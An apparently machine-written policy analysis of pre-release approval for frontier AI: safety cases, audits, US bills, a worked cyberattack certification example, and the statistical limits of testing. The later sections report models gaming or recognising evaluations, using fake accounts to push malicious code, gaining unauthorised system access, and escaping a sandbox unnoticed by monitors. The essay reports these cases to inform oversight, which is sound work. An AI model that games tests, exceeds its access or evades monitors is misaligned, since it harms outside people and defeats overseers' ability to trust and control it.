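A law could also set a limit on the risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of limiting the probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to one in ten million per year. No experiment could measure such a small probability directly, so a developer would have to argue from something measurable, such as whether the model can complete a particular kind of attack.

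The burden of proof may matter more than the numerical threshold. In autumn 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. If the tests were inconclusive, the model could go ahead. In the approach Buhl and colleagues describe, the reviewer assumes a system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe, so the same inconclusive tests would hold it back.

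Safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic then promised to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

### Safety cases as the evidence

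A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The developer writes it, an independent reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether the system is safe enough. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s in industries such as energy and transport, where companies had followed detailed design rules without asking whether the whole installation was safe.

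Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system, its users and its safeguards. The objectives state what "safe enough" means. The arguments break the claim that the system meets those objectives into smaller claims, and the evidence supports each of them. A test report alone is not a safety case, because it does not explain why passing the tests makes serious harm unlikely.

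For a weak model, the developer can argue inability, meaning the model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone tried to use it for one. For a more capable model, the developer must argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its dangerous abilities. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

Unlike safety cases, fixed rules are public, and an inspector can usually tell whether a company has followed them. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and a persuasive but inadequate one might pass. However, rules become outdated and give developers little reason to invent better safeguards. Buhl and colleagues don't think either approach is better in general, but they think several features of frontier AI favour safety cases: there are few developers, they know far more than regulators,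 and experts can't yet specify which precautions are sufficient. A sensible compromise would be to set the required outcome and a minimum set of tests in law, and let developers justify how they meet the rest of the requirement.

There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most practitioners consider them effective. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises much of the work on AI alignment safety cases for neglecting their use throughout a system's life. The paper also notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Developers get much more from a safety case if they revisit it whenever a safeguard fails than if they use it only for the release decision.

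### Who examines the model, and who pays

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy would run the tests. It could demand the model's code, training data and parameters, whereas an EU notified body may see a model's parameters only as a last resort. Government evaluators can use classified knowledge about weapons and do not depend on fees from developers. But they need scarce specialists, and developers can pay those specialists more.

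Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors instead and grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest of four levels, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. At the next level, they see more of the company's confidential material and examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier AI generally and the next one as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. An audit possible today could therefore miss such deception, as the inspections of the breast-implant maker PIP did.

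California has chosen state-designated private verifiers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the bill became law on 9 September 2026. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must take steps to select and regulate "independent verification organizations" and set up working groups on standards. The official summary mentions no duty for developers to use a verifier and no power to stop a model.

An early version of the law gave developers a strong incentive to take part by granting them civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Another version presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. The summary of the final law contains neither provision. A verifier's mistake no longer weakens an injured person's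 claim, but developers have less reason to seek certification.

Payment is a problem for every private scheme. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but a developer could still choose a more lenient evaluator the following year. Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, cooling-off periods between jobs in industry and auditing, and urgent work on other ways to pay. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises company auditors in the United States. The most direct solution would be for developers to pay a levy to the regulator, which would assign the assessor. The AI Act already has the AI Office assign a notified body in a few cases.

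Some developers will soon have outside auditors without any new law. On 3 December 2026, company leaders and the White House's AI task force set deadlines under an existing accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord is not binding, according to a Semafor report quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026). Four weeks is also a short time to negotiate the deep access that Brundage and colleagues consider necessary.

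### Who decides, and how long an approval lasts

Drug regulation is the main precedent for requiring a government decision before sale. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse a drug. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials for safety and effectiveness.

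An AI law would also have to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. An understaffed regulator would let dangerous models through if a missed deadline counted as approval, and would block safe ones if it counted as refusal. The law could allow one extension, with published reasons, and then require a senior official to decide personally.

*Certified Safe* takes most of its procedure from aircraft certification and points out that US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication in 2024. That count excludes the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which US regulators had certified. Boeing had changed the flight-control software of a familiar design, and the regulators did not understand how dangerous the change was.

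Frontier models change much more often than aircraft. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for extra training of up to 10% of the original computation. Once the model exceeds either margin, it needs a new safety case. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding include its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. They also propose combining periodic audits with reviews after major releases or incidents and automated monitoring in between.

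A developer should also have to report outside events that invalidate the argument for its model's safety, even if the model has not changed. For example, someone might publish a reliable way to bypass the model's safeguards.

### Which proposals are moving

The table shows how the main proposals differ.

| Proposal | When the duty applies | Who examines the model | Who can stop it | Status in early December 2026 |
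|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Before training and before release | The developer runs tests and the regulator verifies them | The regulator | Research proposal |
| Safety cases | Before major decisions | An independent reviewer | The company's leaders or a regulator | Used in some developers' frameworks |
| Graded audits | Periodically and after major changes | Private auditors | Nobody, unless a law adds the power | Research proposal |
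| SB 813 | No duty on developers in the official summary | Private verifiers that California designates | Nobody | Law; agency must act by 1 January 2028 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Before access outside the company | Department of Energy | The government, but only if the developer does not cooperate | Not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Before release | Independent verifiers | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced on 3 December |
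| SAFE AI Act | Before internal use and before release | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill was referred to a committee in September 2025 and had not advanced by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. That month, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework and ruled out compulsory licensing before release, as Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*.

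The mood in Congress then changed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Senator Adam Schiff called for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). On 3 December he introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require a licence for each release. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

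The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the sponsors' draft the strongest of the new bills. It would have the government set safety standards and could limit how quickly a developer's models gain new capabilities, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. A revised FRONTIER Act would also allow dangerous models to be blocked, but it sets no binding federal standards. None of these three bills would override stronger state laws.

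Their chances are uncertain. If the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

### A cyberattack requirement, from wording to decision

Suppose a law says that a frontier model must give no material help with a serious cyberattack. Nobody can test a model against that requirement until the regulator defines its terms. The regulator could define a serious attack as one that shuts down an essential service, such as a hospital, for at least a day. It could count help as material if it raises the success rate of people with ordinary programming skills by more than ten percentage points over what they could achieve with the internet and the models on sale on a fixed date.

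The fixed date stops a series of small increases from adding up unnoticed, as they could under the Code's exception for "similarly safe" models.

Suppose a developer wants to sell a new model as an online service. An independent assessor recruits 300 two-person teams, randomly assigns them to three groups, and gives each team a week to break into a copy of a hospital's network. The regulator will accept the result only if the whole plausible range for the increase is below ten points.

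| What the teams could use | Successful teams | Increase | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet and older models | 5 of 100 | | |
| New model without safeguards | 27 of 100 | 22 points | 12 to 32 points |
| New model as customers would get it | 7 of 100 | 2 points | −5 to 9 points |

The developer had hoped to argue that the model was not capable enough to help. The result without safeguards rules that out, so the developer has to argue that its safeguards are effective. Its safety case makes four claims:

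- the version for customers adds less than ten points, as the trial found
- attackers cannot easily get around the safeguards
- outsiders cannot steal the model, since a thief would have the version without safeguards
- staff cannot misuse that version themselves

The assessor examines each claim. Its testers spend 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards and find two ways around them. The developer closes both, and the testers find no others in another 500 hours. An inspection supports the claim about theft. The last claim fails because nobody reads the developer's logs of what its staff do with the unprotected version. The regulator suspends internal use, except for testing, until a separate team reviews the logs every day. An assessment of only the product on sale would have missed this problem.

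The regulator must then decide whether a possible increase of nine points is acceptable. Suppose 50 groups a year would use the model to attempt a real attack. The best estimate of two points would mean one more successful attack a year, and nine points would mean four or five. The regulator judges that too many for general release, even though the model has met the requirement, so it needs a legal power to attach conditions. It uses this power to approve sales only to customers who prove their identity. If this reduces the number of hostile groups to five a year, the best estimate falls to one more successful attack every ten years, and the worst plausible figure to about one every two years.

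The approval lasts six months. It ends sooner if the developer trains the model further using more than 10% of the original training computation, or if someone finds a way around the safeguards that the developer can't fix within 48 hours. A complete assessment would also cover expert attackers and the model acting alone.

Every number in this decision is open to dispute. Hospitals might want a limit of two points, and a software company that uses the model to find its own security flaws might want 20. The procedure lets both see which number they disagree with, provided the regulator publishes the numbers.

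### Objections to approval before release

Critics fear that compulsory approval would protect large firms from competition. If an assessment cost $5 million, it would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 5% to the cost of a $100 million one, so it would burden a newcomer near the threshold more. Large developers also help to write the rules, as Anthropic's draft shows. Supporters can reply that any company able to train a frontier model can afford an assessment, and that start-ups below the threshold would pay nothing. This is convincing as long as the threshold keeps pace with the technology. The regulator could also set fees in proportion to revenue.

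Delaying a model's release costs money and also has safety drawbacks, because a model that helps attackers find weaknesses in software also helps defenders repair them. A country that delays releases may also become less competitive. However, much of the review can take place during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, and hospitals or software companies could have supervised early access. The country could also require approval for every model sold there, wherever its developer is based. Foreign developers could still use unapproved models at home, so some of the competitive disadvantage would remain.

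Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are hard to approve under this system because users can remove the safeguards. The developer in the cyber example could not have published its model and kept its approval. Advocates of open models object that the rule would in practice ban the most capable ones, which researchers and small companies use because they can inspect and adapt them. Open-weight developers could still rely on an inability argument if testers tried to retrain the model for attacks and failed. That would keep most open models on the market and exclude those that add serious danger, which seems right because a developer cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. But refusing approval at home only delays the danger if a developer abroad later publishes an equally dangerous model.

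Private assessors may go easy on the companies that pay them, and experience with medical devices strongly supports this concern. Having the regulator assign and pay assessors would remove the most obvious incentive. Government evaluators don't depend on company fees but face political pressure, particularly in a department such as Commerce, which also promotes American business. Buhl and colleagues add that reviewing safety cases requires subjective judgement, which leaves more room for favours than checking compliance with a rule. Publishing the reasons for decisions and having outsiders audit the regulator would make favours harder to hide.

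The public might also treat a certificate as proof that a model is safe. Critics have made the same complaint about safety cases in older industries, where an adequate case is very hard to write or review. A certificate could state its limits, for example that it covers only attacks by people with ordinary skills and expires in June. Few customers would read that, just as few shoppers know what the CE mark means. But people are not cautious without a certificate either, since more than a billion already use AI without one. The danger is greater among officials and company boards, who might stop looking for problems once they can point to an approval. An expiry date would at least force them to reassess the model.

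## What testing can show about a frontier model before release

A certificate for a frontier model would rest on at least one of three claims: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards stop people from using such an ability, or that the model behaves as intended outside tests. Each claim requires different evidence, and the evidence for the third is currently the weakest.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

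A single success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model might have succeeded with more time, better tools or another attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much time and repeated attempts matter. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens per task than most published tests allow, and let the models submit new answers repeatedly.

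| Tasks | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain from the raised limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Work at a computer terminal | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

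The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. The most relevant results for a certificate come from 71 hacking challenges. All ten models were still improving on these when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so the tests did not show the most the models could do. Newer models also gained more from large token budgets, so an assessor who kept the same limit every year would understate the danger by more each time.

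Better tools have a similar effect. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model, Opus 4.7, wrote software to help a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, with a set of tasks. With no change to the weaker model itself, its accuracy was 71% when the strong model put little effort into the software and 86% when the strong model put in the most. A model could therefore fail every hacking test before release and pass some a year later, once a newer model has built better tools for it.

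Scores can also be too high. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026). An inflated score for a dangerous ability would only make an assessor too cautious. It would be worse if a model recognised the test and failed it on purpose, because the assessor could then underestimate the danger.

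Testing therefore provides strong evidence that a model cannot do a task when the model fails by a wide margin despite a generous budget and expert testers. The evidence is weak if the model only narrowly fails, and a certificate should then at least state how much computation and help the testers used.

### Tests of safeguards

By December 2025, UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its testers needed to find a general method of bypassing safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase.

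This is substantial progress, but it shows only that attacks now take more work. Several hours of expert work will deter a casual user but not a criminal group, and once someone publishes a method, others may be able to copy it in minutes. Protection also varied between companies, so a good result for one developer's model is weak evidence that another's is well protected.

Tests can show that the safeguards withstood a certain amount of expert effort, but not that they will withstand every future attempt.

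### Behaviour when a model suspects a test

Assessors test a model's behaviour by putting it in a situation where it could do something wrong and watching what it does. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Such a test is useful only if the model would behave the same way in a real company.

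Recent models often suspect that a test situation is not real. Before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, UK AISI found that in 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended). The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

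The finding makes good behaviour in tests much less informative, even though the model may not have concluded that it was in a test and the suspicion may not have changed what it did. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves half the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs but only 10% of real tasks, it misbehaves in 2% of test runs and 45% of real tasks. A much safer model that misbehaves in 2% of both would get the same test result.

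Nobody has a good estimate of how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during an automated audit and linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how those choices changed.

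Another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), reports a small experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2, a public Anthropic model, fell from 34% of runs to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison uses a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

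Assessors could make the same comparison for every model before release. A large difference would show that they can't rely on the ordinary results, but a small one would be less informative because the model may respond as if it is being tested with or without the extra line.

### What a clean record proves

Showing that a model rarely fails would take a very large number of tests, even if the model could not recognise them. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failures occur, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is about 3/n.

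Suppose customers will give a model 10 million tasks a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but the trials alone can't show that. Three thousand trials may be enough for a failure that only wastes a customer's time, but even 30 million would leave serious doubt if the failure could shut down a hospital.

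The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which tests of a model rarely are. An assessor might write 30 scenarios and make 100 small variations of each. If the model reacts the same way to every variation of a scenario, the 3,000 trials count as only 30, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%. The correct limit is usually somewhere in between, but an assessor who has seen no failures can't tell where, because that depends on whether failures occur in clusters.

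The trials must also resemble real use. A lift has a maximum load and a fixed number of floors, so an engineer can test the conditions it will meet. No one can list those conditions for a general-purpose model, because its users keep finding new tasks and connecting it to new tools. Suppose customers give a model 10 million tasks a day, 1% of them involve long periods of unsupervised work on the internet, and the model causes serious harm in 5% of those. It would cause serious harm 5,000 times a day, yet a random sample of 3,000 real tasks would have about a 22% chance of containing no failures. If the assessor left out that kind of task, no number of trials would reveal the problem.

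The sample is even less representative if the model suspects it is being tested. If a model behaved well in all 3,000 trials but suspected a test in 96% of them, only 120 trials would show how it behaves without that suspicion. The upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour would rise from 0.1% to 2.5%. Even this is optimistic, because the model might have recognised some of the 120 as tests without saying so, and those trials might have been unusually easy.

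The same rule applies to safeguards, with hours of attack in place of trials. In the cyberattack example, testers worked for 500 hours without finding another way around the safeguards. If such discoveries came at random, the upper limit on their rate would be three per 500 hours. A thousand people who each spent ten hours attacking the public product could then make as many as 60 discoveries, though many might find the same one. The calculation does not account for the possibility that real attackers may be more skilled than the testers or share what they learn.

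### When a test causes harm

Testing a dangerous ability can put outsiders at risk. In July 2026, UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI switched off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately gave it the internet access a real attacker would have. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

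One possible defence is that the model believed its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by recreating the situation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

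Behavioural tests provide stronger grounds for refusing a model's release than for approving it. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested.

Anthropic also had accidents in its own tests. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. All four evaluations came from the same partner. The instructions in each said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

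In October the company reported milder problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026). Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

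UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes it made before resuming: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs them.

These precautions can make a test less informative. A model without internet access may show less of its ability, and a sealed environment may be easier to recognise as a test. Lawmakers who made such tests compulsory would need to set rules on containment and on who pays for damage to outsiders, and to accept that they will sometimes learn less from a safer test.

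### Four models in seven weeks

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. An outside team that spent the Code of Practice's 20 business days on each model would need 16 weeks to assess all four. To keep up with Google alone, an assessor would need two or three teams working at the same time.

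Current outside reviews are also slower than releases. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, which evaluates frontier models, assessed part of a report from August. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based on that report alone. They published it on 20 October, and by 11 November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2. The dates do not show how many days the review took, but a thorough assessment with access to the model would probably take longer than this one did.

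Accidents can stop testing. UK AISI reported an incident on 4 August and could not resume most evaluations until around the start of October. If the law had required its tests before release, every developer would have had to wait or use another assessor.

Developers choose how often they release models, so a law could make them wait until an assessment is finished. That would be reasonable for a large advance, but a full assessment of a cheaper version of an approved model would use scarce experts on a small change. Starting assessments earlier would also help, since UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development.

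### How assessors could keep up

Assessors could spend more of their time on the company, whose procedures change less often than its models. One quality-system audit could cover a year of releases and find mistakes that affect many tests. Anthropic, for example, was preparing for outside scrutiny by gathering transcripts to share with METR when it discovered the incident that its internal search had missed.

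A company's control over a review can limit the review's value. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the METR review, although Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. An audit with full access would provide better evidence, but only about how carefully the company works.

Approving planned changes in advance, as the AI Act allows for high-risk systems that keep learning, would also save time, but the choice of limits matters. Fable 5.2 was a minor update by version number, yet the line about a benchmark affected it far more than it affected Fable 5.1. A plan that allowed any small update would have let this one through without a new assessment. The limits should therefore apply to test results, for example by requiring a new assessment if the cheating rate changes by more than ten percentage points when the model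 is told that it is in a test.

Continuous monitoring most directly addresses the gap between tests and real use because it observes real tasks. Developers commonly use one AI model to check another's actions and written reasoning, and to block harmful actions before they take effect. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

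In one UK AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex steps. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of the model without its safeguards.

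Reading the model's reasoning may not close the gap. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any steps, including some that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that take about six minutes, 凤凰网 reports. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them about a monitor. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring methods are poorly understood.

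A developer could combine monitoring with a limited release. Suppose it offers a new model to a small group of customers for a month, and the monitor finds no serious failure in 3 million tasks. The upper limit on the failure rate would be one in a million if the monitor missed nothing, and two in a million if it caught only half of all failures. Because these tasks would be real, they would be better evidence than 3 million simulated ones. But the result would apply only to similar customers doing similar work, and the first serious failure would harm someone.
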